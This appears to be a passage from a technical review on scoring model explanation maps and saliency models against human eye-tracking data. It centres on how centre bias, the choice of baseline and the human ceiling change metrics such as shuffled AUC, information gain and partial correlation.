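IG = (1/N) Σₙ [ log₂ P(xₙ) − log₂ C(xₙ) ]

The unit of gain is bits per fixation. A gain of one bit means the map gives the fixated points, on average, twice the probability that the prior does. A gain of zero means the map predicts gaze no better than the prior.

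The five-cell picture from the first section shows how differently the same map can score on the two measures. Human fixations were distributed as (0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.15, 0.25), the centre prior was (0.05, 0.20, 0.50, 0.20, 0.05), and the map marking the object on the right was (0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.60).

For shuffled AUC, take the fixations in cell 5, where the map has its highest value. They win against comparison points in the other four cells, which are 95 percent of the total, and tie with the remaining 5 percent. That gives 0.975. Doing the same for every cell and weighting by the share of human fixations gives

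0.25 × 0.975 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.125 ≈ 0.60

where the last term covers cells 1 and 2, which have the same map value. For information gain, cells 1 and 4 contribute nothing because the map and the prior agree there. The rest is

0.25 × log₂(0.60/0.05) + 0.40 × log₂(0.10/0.50) + 0.15 × log₂(0.05/0.20) ≈ 0.90 − 0.93 − 0.30 = −0.33 bits

Here are the results for this map and three others:

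| Map | Standard AUC | Shuffled AUC | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre prior | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Map that marks the object | 0.57 | 0.60 | −0.33 |
| Human distribution | 0.66 | 0.50 | +0.33 |
| Human distribution ÷ centre prior | 0.52 | 0.61 | −0.33 |

(The centre prior is below 0.5 on shuffled AUC because people looked at the middle of this picture less than usual. Over a whole dataset it would average about 0.5.)

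The map that marks the object scores well under shuffled AUC but poorly under information gain, because it gives a probability of only 0.10 to the cell that received 40 percent of the fixations. Multiplying the map by the centre prior and rescaling the result to sum to 1 raises its information gain to +0.19 bits. The map's information about the object is unchanged, but it now also accounts for the central fixations. Researchers who use information gain on an explanation map therefore need to decide whether to add a centre bias first, because this can change the sign of the score.

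Zeros are another problem, because a single fixation where a map assigns zero probability makes its information gain minus infinity. The MIT benchmark avoids this by adding a tiny constant, but the penalty is still large. When Bylinskii and colleagues used one viewer's fixation map to predict the other viewers' gaze, it had an information gain of −8.49 bits, compared with −1.24 for a uniform map, although it did much better than the uniform map on AUC. Grad-CAM sets negative cells to zero, so its maps would have the same problem unless researchers smoothed them or mixed in some uniform probability.

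### Should a map lose credit for predicting central fixations?

In the five-cell example, the true distribution of human gaze has a shuffled AUC of about 0.50, which is chance. No map can predict the fixations better than their own distribution, yet the map that nearly ignores the centre scores higher.

Bylinskii and colleagues object to shuffled AUC because it gives a model no credit for correctly predicting that people look at the middle of a picture. When they do, the fixations and the comparison points come from the same area. When Bylinskii and colleagues ranked the models on MIT300 by each of eight measures, the shuffled AUC ranking correlated little with most of the others, which they attribute to its penalty for models that include a centre bias. They argue that looking at the centre is part of how people view pictures in the laboratory, so a score for predicting gaze shouldn't necessarily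 discount it.

This objection is stronger for saliency models than for explanation maps, because a saliency model is supposed to predict all fixations, including habitual ones. An explanation map is supposed to mark what another model used, so there is no reason for it to include a human viewing habit. But shuffled AUC can still be unfair to an explanation map when the model used a subject in the middle of the picture.

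Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, reply that the mistake is to use one map for every measure. They start from a model's predicted distribution of fixations, p, and derive the map that should score best under each measure. For shuffled AUC, the task is to tell a fixation on this image from a point drawn from the centre prior, C. Given two points, x₁ and x₂, the probability of the pair is p(x₁)C(x₂) if x₁ is the fixation and C(x₁)p(x₂) if x₂ is. The first is larger exactly when p(x₁)/C(x₁) is greater than p(x₂)/C(x₂), so the best map is p divided by C. This is the map in the last row of the five-cell example, and it gets the highest shuffled AUC there. For standard AUC, NSS and information gain, the best map is p itself. For Pearson correlation, it is approximately p with the same blur as the fixation map.

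They tested this with simulated fixations from a known distribution, and each kind of map did best on the measures it was designed for. They then turned six real saliency models into probability distributions and scored them on MIT1003. With the models' original maps, the rankings were very inconsistent across seven measures. When they used the map designed for each measure, all seven gave the same ranking, with the neural network DeepGaze II first.

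This works well for saliency models but is hard to apply to explanation maps. A Grad-CAM map doesn't come from a predicted distribution of fixations, so there is no p to divide by the prior. Researchers could fit one, as Kümmerer and colleagues did for the older saliency models, by finding the rescaling of map values and the centre bias that best predict human gaze. The score would then depend partly on the fitted centre bias, so a fair comparison would need to fit every map the same way, including a blank one.

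### How the baseline changes the result

The same model can look good or mediocre depending on the baseline. Kümmerer and colleagues (2014) estimated that other viewers' fixations on the same picture predicted gaze 2.1 bits better than a uniform map. A centre prior from other pictures accounted for 0.89 of those bits, or 42 percent. The best saliency model of the time, a neural network called eDN, reached 1.29 bits. That is 62 percent of the way from the uniform map to the prediction from other viewers' fixations, but only 34 percent of the way if the centre prior is the starting point. Many of the older models did worse than the centre prior when they had no fitted centre bias.

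This prior came from where people looked, whereas Hayes and Henderson's baseline came from each model's own maps. Comparing a model with its own average map shows how much of its score comes from its built-in centre bias, while comparing it with a prior from human gaze shows whether it predicts gaze any better than a map of where people usually look. An explanation map could beat one baseline but not the other.

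A prior from human gaze also includes some photographer bias. Kümmerer and colleagues repeated their analysis on 200 greyscale pictures that were random crops of larger photographs, so the main subject was no longer usually in the middle. The best available model there, GBVS, gained only 22 percent of what was possible over the prior. (The code for eDN was not yet available. The pictures also contained no people, so the crops may not be the only reason for the difference.)

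More recent models explicitly account for the overlap between image content and the centre bias. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) introduced DeepGaze MSDB, which combines image features from two large pretrained networks with a centre prior. The prior partly reflects image content, whose effect on gaze the model already predicts from the image. Adding the full prior would count that effect twice, so the model can reduce the prior's weight by an amount that varies between datasets.

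With average settings from four other datasets, the model gained 0.54 bits over the centre prior on DAEMONS, a dataset it was not trained on. Adjusting fewer than 20 settings to DAEMONS raised the gain to 1.15 bits. These settings control the centre bias, the blur, the contrast of the map and the weight of different image scales, so the improvement did not come from the centre bias alone. Even so, more than half of the final gain depended on these dataset-specific settings. AUC rose only from 0.800 to 0.840.

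### Where the benchmarks stand now

Saliency models have improved so much that one has exceeded a benchmark's estimate of the human ceiling. Kümmerer and colleagues reported that DeepGaze MSDB was the best model on all three datasets of the MIT/Tübingen benchmark (MIT300, CAT2000 and COCO-Freeview). On COCO-Freeview, it gained 1.07 bits over the centre prior, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.87 bits.

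A model can score higher than this ceiling because the ceiling is itself an estimate from a limited number of viewers. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, produced a better one. The usual method puts a blur of the same width around every fixation, which is too wide for a small face that everyone looks at and too narrow for a region with only a few scattered fixations. They adjust the width to the local density:

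hⱼ = α / √p₀(xⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the width of the blur around fixation j, p₀ is a first estimate of the density made with a fixed width, and α is a constant. They then mix the resulting map with a centre prior, a uniform map and the prediction of DeepGaze MSDB. For each image, they choose the widths and mixing weights that best predict the fixations of a viewer left out of the estimate.

The new ceilings are higher than the model's scores on all three datasets:

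| Dataset | DeepGaze MSDB, bits | New ceiling, bits | DeepGaze MSDB, AUC | New ceiling, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT300 | 1.26 | 1.45 | 0.894 | 0.905 |
| CAT2000 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| COCO-Freeview | 1.07 | 1.14 | 0.897 | 0.900 |

The best saliency model now captures 87 to 94 percent of the information that the ceiling has beyond the centre prior. The 34 percent for eDN in 2014 was measured with a different ceiling and different pictures, but the improvement is large. The remaining failures include paintings, text that matters more than its size suggests, and objects that stand out only because of the rest of the scene.

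Agrawal and colleagues use a saliency model to help estimate the ceiling for saliency models, which sounds circular. They answer that the model contributes only what it has learned from other images, and that they always test the mixture on a viewer whose fixations they left out of the blurred map. DeepGaze MSDB had seen some of those viewers' gaze on other pictures during training, but a version trained without those viewers changed the result by only 0.014 bits on a test set of 75 images. Much of the improvement also remains without the saliency model. The ceiling will probably rise again as models improve, so percentages of it are provisional.

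These findings also matter for explanation maps, because many gaze-agreement scores use fixation maps with a fixed blur. Agrawal and colleagues found that the common width of one degree performed so badly that they recommend abandoning it. A better estimate of human gaze changes only the ceiling for AUC, NSS and information gain, because these measures use the fixations directly. Pearson correlation compares each model with the fixation map, so a better estimate also changes the models' scores and could change which model ranks first.

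## Grad-CAM maps compared with gaze, deliberate looking and drawn outlines

Many saliency models score higher against human gaze because their maps are bright in the middle, where people tend to look. An explanation map may not share this tendency, so centre bias could lower its score. Müller and colleagues thought they saw this happen with landscape photographs. They also had people mark the relevant areas by hand, which gives a human map that doesn't depend on gaze habits.

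### Three human maps for each picture

The 25 participants sorted the same 60 photographs three times. Twenty showed a single object (a lighthouse or a windmill), 20 showed a room (an office or a dining room) and 20 showed a landscape (a desert or a wheat field). In the first round, participants pressed one of six keys to name the category while an eye tracker recorded their spontaneous gaze. In the second, they were also asked to look deliberately at the areas that mattered most for their decision. In the third, they pressed the key and then drew an outline around the most relevant area with a mouse. The researchers pooled everyone's data into one map for each photograph and task.

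The model was ResNet-152, a convolutional network design from 2016, so the results describe an older generation of classifiers. Müller and colleagues trained it to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and the correct category was among its top five predictions 85 percent of the time. They drew each Grad-CAM map for the true category, even when the network ranked another higher. If the network classified a lighthouse as an oil rig, the map still showed which parts of the image supported "lighthouse".

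The areas compared for the Dice overlap each covered 5 percent of the picture, so two areas in random positions would overlap by 0.05 on average. These are the scores against Grad-CAM, which are the same in the journal version of 2024:

| Pictures | Dice, spontaneous gaze | Dice, deliberate looking | Dice, drawing | Pearson, spontaneous gaze | Pearson, deliberate looking | Pearson, drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
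| Objects | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Rooms | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Landscapes | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

Drawing overlapped most with the Grad-CAM maps for objects. For rooms, spontaneous gaze overlapped least, and for landscapes the three tasks did not differ reliably. Drawing also correlated much more strongly with the maps (Pearson) than either gaze task did, for every kind of picture. The researchers had expected gaze, at least when deliberate, to agree with Grad-CAM better than drawing would.

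### Did central gaze lower the landscape scores?

The explanation that central gaze lowered the landscape scores rests on visual inspection. Müller and colleagues saw no sign that Grad-CAM favoured an uninformative centre the way people did, but they did not measure how central either kind of map was. They also list as a limitation that neither Dice nor correlation controls for central bias.

A rough calculation suggests that the centre can't explain most of the difference between landscapes and objects. Suppose that in landscapes the central part of the gaze area never overlapped Grad-CAM, and the rest overlapped as well as gaze did for objects, at 0.40. About two thirds of the gaze area would have to be central to bring the total down to 0.13. But Müller and colleagues describe gaze in landscapes as widely dispersed, with the strongest 5 percent breaking up into separate blobs.

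Dispersed attention alone may produce a low score. When the researchers analysed dining rooms and offices separately, dining rooms scored as well as lighthouses and windmills, probably because people's attention and the Grad-CAM maps were both concentrated on the table. Offices scored as low as deserts and wheat fields. People's attention was spread across the office, and the researchers mention no particular bias towards the centre there.

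They also repeated the analysis with only the first fixation. Early fixations are usually the most central, so the scores should have fallen further if central gaze were keeping them down. The average overlap went from 0.24 to 0.26 for spontaneous gaze and from 0.26 to 0.25 for deliberate looking, with only minor changes for each kind of picture. This is weak evidence against the idea that central gaze lowers the scores, because people took only 2.1 seconds on average to respond, so the full maps already consist largely of early fixations.

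Hand-drawn outlines can also test whether centre bias lowers the agreement between gaze and Grad-CAM, because they don't depend on where the eyes go first. Where the bias is the problem, drawings should agree with Grad-CAM better than gaze does. In landscapes, where the researchers noticed the bias, the overlap between drawings and Grad-CAM was only 0.06, about what chance would give.

However, the 5 percent cut-off may partly explain this result. Some people outlined all the sand in a desert, and others only a small patch of it. Together, the outlines covered 60.5 percent of the average landscape, compared with 22.6 percent for spontaneous gaze. Adding up such outlines gives a broad area of similar values, so the top 5 percent depends on where a few outlines happen to overlap. The correlation of 0.55 suggests that the drawings did match Grad-CAM's general layout.

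Drawing had almost the same lead over gaze for objects and rooms as for landscapes, where it scored 0.55 against 0.30, so the lead can't come from something peculiar to landscapes. The lead has at least two other possible causes, so 0.55 may not be the score Grad-CAM gets once centre bias is gone.

Objects irrelevant to the category attract people's gaze. For example, people looked at boats in lighthouse pictures but rarely included them in their outlines. Grad-CAM ignored boats near lighthouses by the sea, though it did mark a car next to a lighthouse in a city.

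The other possible explanation is the size and shape of the maps. Grad-CAM gives some weight to every part of the picture, whereas every gaze map left more than 60 percent of it blank. Müller and colleagues doubt that size explains the result, because drawings and gaze correlated better with each other for rooms and landscapes than for objects, even though their sizes differed more there. For objects, the drawn and fixated areas were about equally large, yet drawings still matched Grad-CAM better than gaze did.

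Sharpness may matter more than total area. Fixations left small, sharp peaks on the gaze maps, while Grad-CAM's cells were coarse. In a large frame, two round Gaussian blobs with the same centre, one *b* times as wide as the other, have a correlation of about 2b/(1 + b²). If one is three times as wide, the correlation is only 0.6 despite the shared centre. A drawn outline covers a whole object, so it probably resembles a coarse Grad-CAM map more closely than a few sharp fixations do.

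### What a re-analysis would need

Müller and colleagues have published their pictures, recordings and code, so other researchers could test the explanation directly. They would first need a centre prior for each task. The photographs of lighthouses and windmills probably have their subject near the middle, which would add photographer bias to the prior. A prior from the other 19 landscapes would avoid this, but it would be noisier and could reflect a horizon that those pictures share.

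They would then have to measure how central the Grad-CAM maps are, because the size of any correction depends on it. "No sign of centre bias" could mean that Grad-CAM is indifferent to the centre or that it avoids it. Suppose gaze correlates with the prior at 0.38, the figure for the central Gaussian on MIT300. If Grad-CAM is indifferent, with a correlation of zero, partial correlation raises its landscape score only from 0.30 to

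0.30 / √(1 − 0.38²) ≈ 0.32

If Grad-CAM avoids the centre, with a correlation of −0.3, the corrected score is

(0.30 + 0.38 × 0.3) / √((1 − 0.38²)(1 − 0.3²)) ≈ 0.47

So centre bias could have cost the model almost nothing or a good deal, and looking at the maps can't settle which.

The correction for central bias would have to use maps pooled across participants. Christian and colleagues computed partial correlations separately for each person and image, but many of the Dresden participants made too few fixations on a picture for that, sometimes only one. Comparing maps from random halves of the participants would show how closely people agree with each other, which would serve as a ceiling for the model's score.

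The two rival causes also need checking. Researchers could mask out boats, people and farm machinery before scoring, and blur all the maps to the same width. They could also compare each Grad-CAM map with gaze on the other landscapes, as Peacock and colleagues did for saliency models. But with only 20 landscapes, small effects would be hard to detect.

### A study in which the bias probably helped

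An earlier comparison of Grad-CAM with gaze shows the opposite risk. In *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021) showed 420 pictures of animals, people and objects to 45 participants, placing each picture to the left or right of where the participant was looking. They divided each picture into 16 equal blocks and checked whether participants' average early fixation fell in the same block as the peak of the Grad-CAM map.

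The researchers compared two networks with the same training. ResNet18, a standard design, matched people on 11.67 percent of pictures. vNet, in which each layer responds to a larger part of the picture, as in the human visual system, matched them on 17.14 percent. Chance was 6.25 percent. They concluded that vNet had more human-like priorities.

But they also found that almost all the average fixations were in the centre blocks. A 4 × 4 grid has four centre blocks, so at least one must have received about a quarter of the fixations. Always choosing that block would match people about 25 percent of the time or more, which is better than either network. vNet's peaks were mostly in the centre blocks and ResNet18's were more often near the edges, so this difference alone may explain vNet's advantage. A chance level of one in 16 wrongly assumes that people look at every block equally often.

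### Replacing gaze with a deliberate choice

If gaze brings viewing habits into the human map, researchers could instead ask people what matters. This seems to work well for pictures of single objects. People drew around the lighthouse and left out the boats, and their outlines differed only in how carefully they followed the edges.

Some gaze that looks like distraction is probably relevant, though. When an office image contained a person, participants always looked at that person, while Grad-CAM marked a face only once. Participants also included these people in their outlines, so they apparently considered them evidence of an office. Discarding such fixations as bias would hide a real difference between participants and the model.

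A drawn outline records what people believe they used to recognize a scene, and they may be wrong. People can recognize a scene before they move their eyes, and they have little access to how they did it. They may outline the thing that defines the category and leave out surroundings that helped them. Müller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people ranked ready-made image segments by relevance and neglected context that the networks used. In their own experiment, some participants did the opposite and outlined almost the entire office.

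People's choices of what to outline can also be arbitrary. One patch of desert sand is as good as another, so two people who outline different patches don't disagree about what a desert is. They probably have no shared opinion about which sand matters, so averaging their outlines doesn't recover one.

Deliberate looking was meant to combine the advantages of spontaneous gaze and drawn outlines, but it produced nearly the same maps as spontaneous gaze. The two overlapped by 0.66 for objects, 0.54 for rooms and 0.44 for landscapes. People may already look at what matters when they have a category to name, or they may keep their viewing habits even when instructed. Because the tasks came in a fixed order, people may also have returned to places they remembered. Other methods fall between looking and drawing, such as the mouse-based deblurring of Das and colleagues (2017).

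No method of selection removes photographer bias. If a lighthouse is in the middle of the picture, its outline is too, and a central blob will score well against both gaze and drawings. Researchers who use drawings therefore still need a centre-only baseline.

Higher agreement with a model is also no reason to prefer one kind of human map. Müller and colleagues point out that this would be circular when the aim is to test how similar people and models are. They recommend drawing when the relevant area is obvious and gaze when it's a matter of preference, because gaze maps vary less. That is sensible, but it means relying on gaze for landscapes, where they noticed the centre bias. The bias can make gaze maps more consistent, too, if everyone looks at the same empty middle. Researchers who follow the advice should correct for the centre in exactly these pictures. (A later Dresden experiment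 tried an outside criterion, having people and networks classify the selected segments.)

### Six human measures without a centre baseline

Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, used a wider range of human measures on only 25 pictures. They took gaze recordings from an existing dataset for three tasks: free viewing, searching for an object and searching for whatever stood out. Online, 4,050 participants supplied three more measures:

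- Nine people per picture rated how recognizable small circular patches were, much as in the meaning maps of Hayes and Henderson.
- Others judged whether a red dot on the picture had moved slightly, which shows where people notice small changes.
- The rest reproduced a dot's position from memory, each starting from the previous person's answer, until the dots gathered around landmarks.

The researchers combined all six measures into one map per picture that captured what they had in common, then compared it with explanation maps from networks such as AlexNet, ResNet and an early vision transformer. The average correlation was 0.27 for Grad-CAM and two related methods, and 0.51 for guided backpropagation, which traces the output back to individual pixels and keeps only positive signals. The best combination of method and network reached 0.71 and used AlexNet, the oldest and one of the simplest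 networks in the study. The explanation method accounted for 35.9 percent of the variation in scores and the network design for 25.3 percent, so a low score for Grad-CAM may be due more to Grad-CAM than to the network.

Langlois and colleagues did not include a centre prior or correct for one. Three of the six measures come from gaze, and the maps from the three viewing tasks correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.86. Central fixation bias probably explains some of that agreement. Viewing habits don't affect the patch ratings, because people judged each patch separately, but photographer bias still can.

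A baseline matters more because of how the maps were blurred. *Passive Attention* reports in its appendix that each method's maps were smoothed by whatever amount gave the highest correlation with the human maps. Fitting the blur on half of the pictures and testing it on the rest gave the same result, 0.71 for the best method. This rules out overfitting to particular pictures, but not a contribution from centre bias, which both halves would share.

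Two masking experiments come closer to a control. In one, 3,600 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second with half of the area hidden. They recognized a picture better when a network's map for that picture determined which half they saw than when a map for another picture did. However, the researchers randomly rotated the other maps and kept only those that correlated with the picture's own map at less than 0.4. If the picture's own map was central, this would have excluded most central replacements, so some of the advantage could come from seeing the middle of the picture.

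The second experiment was a fairer test. The researchers masked each picture with its own human map and with the human maps of the 24 other pictures, then measured how well the networks kept their original classification. The other pictures' maps share any general central tendency, but each picture's own map still preserved the classification better for every human measure, though the advantage was smaller for gaze maps than for patch ratings. So the human maps contain picture-specific information that the networks can use. We can't tell from this how much of the 0.71 depends on the centre. When the pictures were considered individually, the advantage was statistically significant for only five of the 25.

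### Comparisons with newer models

Researchers have since compared newer networks with both gaze and deliberate selections, though none of the studies below had people do several tasks on the same pictures, as in the Dresden design. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used ClickMe maps, in which people marked the parts of a picture that help to recognize it. Attention rollout from a vision transformer correlated with these maps at 0.39. Training meant to bring the network's explanations closer to human ones left this correlation almost unchanged, at 0.38, but changed gradient-based maps a great deal. As in the AlexNet-era results, the score depends heavily on the explanation method.

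Stefani and colleagues included Vision Mamba, a newer design that processes image patches as a sequence without attention. They measured how closely its map matched a radiologist's gaze on chest X-rays using Jensen–Shannon similarity, which treats both maps as probability distributions and runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical maps. Vision Mamba scored 0.82, but the Pearson correlation between the two maps was −0.01. They conclude that the model's map marks the right region with the wrong intensities.

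A nearly uniform map could produce the same pattern. If the radiologist's gaze were spread evenly over 80 percent of the X-ray, a uniform map would have a similarity of 0.89 without locating anything. The high score is hard to interpret because they did not use a uniform map or a centre prior as a baseline. They also found that a vision transformer agreed better with the radiologist when they froze most of its weights during training (0.65 against 0.48), although it classified the X-rays less accurately. This result is hard to interpret for the same reason, since the transformer's maps may have become broader or more central.

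*HumanVQA* (2026) compares how much of the picture the maps cover, using eleven open-weight models and gaze from three to five people per picture. Coverage doesn't depend on location, so a model can't do better just by marking the middle. Central gaze can still affect the comparison, because fixations that cluster in one place cover less of the picture.

Newer models can also differ from people in how strongly they favour the centre of an image. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), people favoured the centre both when searching and when viewing freely, but the fixation points the models produced favoured it only in free viewing. People's centre bias could therefore lower these models' scores on search tasks, as Müller and colleagues suspected it did for landscapes.

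## Attention weights in question answering and captioning

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) tested whether attention weights, then still new in question-answering models, fall where a person would look for the answer. Large-scale eye tracking was difficult and expensive, so they showed online workers a blurred picture with a question about it and had them rub the mouse over the parts they would need to see clearly. They used the rubbed areas as the map of human attention.

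Das and colleagues tried three versions of this task and compared them by showing the partly sharpened pictures to new workers, who answered the same questions. The new workers were right 75.2 percent of the time when the first group hadn't known the answer, 78.7 percent when it had, and 71.2 percent when it had also seen the sharp original. People who saw the fully sharp picture were right 80.0 percent of the time. Das and colleagues chose the version in which the first group knew the answer but hadn't seen the original, and collected maps for 58,475 training and 1,374 test pairs of pictures and questions.

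The models were a stacked attention network and a hierarchical co-attention network, which produces separate maps for words, phrases and the whole question. A saliency model trained on gaze data from three-second free viewing was added for comparison. All the maps were shrunk to 14 × 14 cells and compared using Spearman correlation.

| Map | All test pairs | Without centre-like human maps |
|---|---|---|
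| Stacked attention | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Co-attention, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Co-attention, question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Other people | 0.623 | – |

The saliency model ignores the question, yet it scored almost twice as high as the best question-answering model. Das and colleagues suspected that centre bias was the reason. A synthetic central map had a correlation of 0.877 with the saliency maps and 0.458 with the human maps, so it also beat every question-answering model. Selvaraju and colleagues found Grad-CAM's score of 0.136 on this dataset surprisingly good, but they did not compare it with a central map, which scores more than three times as high.

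To remove the bias, Das and colleagues dropped every human map that correlated positively with the central map and scored the models again on the rest (last column of the table). The saliency model's score fell below zero, while the scores of all four attention maps stayed above zero. They concluded that attention weights match people better than saliency does once the central bias is discounted.

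This conclusion depends on how Das and colleagues corrected for central bias. They kept only human maps that avoid the centre, so a central map is bound to do badly. Partial correlation penalises such a map less. Putting the average correlations into the formula gives the saliency model about 0.22 after correction. The best attention map would beat that only if its own correlation with the central map was below about 0.15, and Das and colleagues do not report that correlation. The standard errors also grew from 0.004 to between 0.009 and 0.012, which suggests that only 150 to 270 of the 1,374 pairs were left.

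Dropping the central maps may also discard valid evidence. As Das and colleagues point out, people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures, so many questions are probably about a salient object in the middle, which is where someone answering them should look.

### How later studies used a centre baseline

Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017), in *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, trained a network on the 58,475 human maps to predict new ones. It scored 0.668 on the test pairs, higher than the 0.623 between people. Their results table repeats the earlier models' raw scores but omits the saliency model and the second scoring, so readers can't tell how much of the network's large lead over the earlier models comes from learning the central bias.

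A model can score above 0.623, the average correlation between pairs of people, because that average isn't a true maximum. Suppose each person's map is a shared pattern plus individual noise, and two people's maps correlate at ρ. The shared pattern without noise then correlates with each person's map at √ρ, which is about 0.79 here. The human ceiling in the captioning experiment below also comes from comparing pairs of people, so scores given as percentages of it look closer to perfect than they are.

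Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021) used an eye tracker instead of a mouse in *VQA-MHUG*, recording 49 people as they answered questions about pictures, with three people for each of 3,990 question-picture pairs. On the pairs that the two datasets share, a synthetic central fixation correlated at 0.473 with this gaze and at 0.339 with the mouse-drawn maps of Das and colleagues. Das and colleagues' own figure for their maps was 0.458, so the baseline clearly varies with the choice of pictures or the shape of the synthetic fixation. Sharpening with a mouse seems to weaken the central bias without removing it.

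Five question-answering models scored between 0.509 and 0.602 against human gaze. The lowest score was less than 0.04 above the central fixation baseline and the highest was 0.13 above it, so zero is a poor reference point for judging the models. The comparison is rough because the baseline comes from only part of the dataset.

The most accurate model, which answered 70.2 percent of the questions correctly, had the lowest score. It spread its attention over a plain grid, whereas the other four assigned weights to rectangular boxes around likely objects. These boxes tend to overlap in the middle of a picture, so adding up their weights could produce a central peak even if a model weighted all boxes equally. Sood and colleagues measured the central bias but did not remove it from the scores, so it remains unclear whether the grid model attended to less relevant places or only to less central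 ones.

*AiR* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) recorded the gaze of 20 people as they answered questions about pictures in a virtual-reality headset. Of the 1,422 questions, 934 drew both right and wrong answers. Averaged over all pictures, gaze for right answers and gaze for wrong answers had a correlation of 0.997, so both groups favoured the centre about equally. Researchers could therefore score a model's map against each group's gaze and take the difference. This would mostly cancel the centre bias and leave the places where only the successful viewers looked.

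Three years after Das and colleagues, He, Tavakoli and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on captioning models in *Human Attention in Image Captioning*. They had five people describe 1,000 pictures aloud, and found that the speakers' gaze was less central than that of people viewing the same pictures freely. A saliency model again matched human gaze better than a captioning model's attention weights did, with an NSS of 1.618 against 1.128. This time centre bias can't be the whole reason, because the saliency model also scored higher on shuffled AUC (0.677 against 0.622), which corrects for that bias.

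### Four captioning models and a blob in the middle

Christian and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the correction, building four captioning models to find out which part of a model makes its attention resemble human gaze. A captioning model has an encoder, which turns the picture into a grid of patches, and a decoder, which writes the caption one word at a time. The researchers paired each of two encoders, a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT), with each of two decoders, an LSTM and a Transformer. The LSTM, an older design, keeps a running summary of the words so far and computes one set of patch weights for each new word. The Transformer has 32 attention heads in four layers. The researchers trained all four models on the same 414,000 or so captions with the same settings.

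The test set was 200 everyday photographs from COCO, each with at least one visible person. In the Describe task, 22 students described the whole scene. In the Social task, another 27 picked one person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to. The models had extra training on 3,299 captions for the Social task. For every student and photograph, Christian and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between the model's map and the student's fixation map. They then averaged these correlations and divided the average by the human ceiling.

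On raw scores, the decoder explained the most variance in agreement, at 43 percent, compared with 9 percent for the encoder. The LSTM models scored higher in both tasks, and the CNN was the better encoder with either decoder.

Christian and colleagues also scored their centre prior. In the Describe task, it reached 94 percent of the human ceiling, more than any of the four models. These are the scores as percentages of the ceiling, before and after partial correlation:

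| Map | Describe, raw | Describe, corrected | Social, raw | Social, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | 89 | 54 | 89 | 68 |
| ViT-LSTM | 83 | 63 | 81 | 66 |
| CNN-Transformer | 61 | 48 | 74 | 54 |
| ViT-Transformer | 48 | 36 | 57 | 52 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 94 | 89 | 86 | 78 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66 | 32 | 76 | 54 |
| GBVS | 92 | 21 | 76 | 20 |
| Itti and Koch | 42 | 41 | 37 | 35 |
| Spectral residual | 77 | 72 | 68 | 60 |
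| Edge energy | 80 | 66 | 67 | 53 |
| Mask of people | 80 | 72 | 98 | 92 |
| Blobs on faces | 79 | 54 | 87 | 67 |
| Centre prior | 94 | −3 | 74 | −2 |

Molmo and Qwen3.5 are large vision-language models that other organisations trained. Spectral residual is a saliency model that marks parts of a picture with unusual fine detail, and edge energy measures how sharply brightness changes. The masks and face blobs come from human annotations of the photographs.

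### What the correction changed

GBVS is the clearest example of how a raw score can mislead. In the Describe task, its score was slightly higher than the best trained model's, though not significantly so. But its maps correlate at 0.93 with the centre prior, and after correction its score was only a fifth of the ceiling.

The trained models depended less on the centre, but still a good deal. The centre's contribution to a score is roughly the map's correlation with the centre prior multiplied by the prior's correlation with gaze. In the Describe task, this is 0.55 × 0.233 for CNN-LSTM, or about 0.13 of its raw score of 0.222. For ViT-LSTM it is about 0.10 of 0.206. These are estimates because the maps' correlations with the prior are averages over both tasks. CNN-LSTM had a higher raw score because its maps were more central. With the prior removed, ViT-LSTM led by 63 to 54.

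That reversal weakens the finding about encoders. In the Social task, the CNN's raw advantage was 8 points with an LSTM decoder and 17 with a Transformer, and correction cut both to 2 points. In the Describe task, the CNN kept its lead after correction only with the Transformer decoder. Christian and colleagues report no significance test for the encoders after correction, so their conclusion that CNNs align better with human gaze rests on the raw scores, which include the centre.

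The decoder result held up better. All four models still agreed with gaze more than the prior could explain, and each LSTM model still scored above the Transformer model with the same encoder. Three of these four differences were significant; the exception was the CNN pair in the Describe task, where the LSTM's lead shrank from 28 points to 6 (p = 0.055). Averaged over the two encoders, the LSTM's lead fell from about 32 points to 17 in the Describe task and from about 20 to 14 in the Social task. The choice of decoder still seems to affect agreement with gaze, but by about half as much in the Describe task as the raw scores suggest.

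The correction also changes how the small models compare with the large ones. Christian and colleagues observe that CNN-LSTM did about as well as Molmo and Qwen3.5, despite having about 63 million parameters to their seven to nine billion. But CNN-LSTM is close to Molmo only in the raw scores. In the Describe task, Molmo still reached 89 percent of the ceiling after correction, while CNN-LSTM reached 54 percent. Qwen3.5 lost half its score and ended below all four trained models. Parameter count evidently doesn't determine the corrected score, since the two large models ended up at opposite ends of the table.

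Even at 89 percent of the corrected ceiling, Molmo is far from a perfect prediction, because that ceiling is only the correlation between pairs of people, 0.203. By the square-root argument above, a map of what they all share would reach about 0.45, and Molmo reached 0.18.

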